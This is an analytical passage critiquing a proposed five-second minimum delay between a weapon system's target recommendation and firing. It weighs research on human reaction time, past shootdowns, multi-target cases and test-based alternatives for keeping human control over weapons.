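The main advantage of requiring a minimum wait between recommendation and firing is that an inspector could check it. The weapon's log would record both times, which are much easier to verify than "appropriate" judgement. The rule would also prevent a designer from treating half a second as enough time for a human decision. In many attacks the wait would make little difference, because the target is stationary, like a parked truck, or moves only a short way. A fast boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds.

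Viteznik derives the five-second figure from two kinds of research, and it falls between the limits they suggest. Studies of drivers taking back control suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that the benefit of more time tapers off after about seven. Studies of combat identification found that delays of around ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

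The driving research supports having a lower limit more strongly than it supports setting that limit at five seconds. Five seconds is at the bottom of the range of time budgets that Liang and colleagues found in such studies, and drivers have an easier task than weapon operators. In the example with a median of 20 seconds, about 0.3% of responses would come within five seconds. Even if an alert crew had a median of 10 seconds, only about 8% would.

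The upper limit has a different problem, because the identification studies give a reason to avoid stale data but don't show that a longer wait is harmful. An operator working from ten-second-old data sees an outdated picture, but one who waits ten seconds while watching a live display gains information.

Viteznik also uses the Tornado shootdown and writes that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. If the RAF board's estimate of about a minute is right, the crew had far more than the proposed minimum, and the case is better evidence that time alone doesn't correct a mistaken belief.

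The exclusion for incoming munitions is a harder problem, because it removes the five-second rule's protection when something else is mistaken for a munition. In all three shootdowns described earlier, the computer or the crew had mistaken a jet for an incoming missile, so the rule probably wouldn't have applied.

Removing the exclusion would make the rule unworkable for close defence, where a rocket can arrive in well under five seconds. Viteznik accepts this, and also raises the objection that an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed would gain an advantage. She answers that American systems already work with delays from slow data links and limited computing power. But a force might regard those delays as faults to fix, and the delays give an operator time to think only if the recommendation is already on the screen.

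If several targets appeared at once, the minimum decision time would have to apply to each in turn. If the system recommended five targets together and allowed fire on all of them after five seconds, the operator would have an average of one second for each. With a separate five-second minimum for each decision, the operator would have to wait 25 seconds before firing on the fifth target.

Viteznik presents five seconds as a minimum and wants longer waits where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. The danger is that manufacturers would provide only the minimum, and officials would treat a five-second veto as adequate because it was legal. Sharkey's objection to brief vetoes would apply fully to such a veto.

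A regulator could instead base the wait on test results. Outside urgent defence, a weapon would have to wait long enough for 95% of tested responses to finish, which is about 46 seconds in the earlier example. An inspector could check that wait in the same log, but setting it would require many more trials, and crews would need new trials whenever their task changed. If an engagement left only 40 seconds, the force would have to make the task quicker, accept and declare a higher rate of late responses, or make the decision in advance by setting limits.
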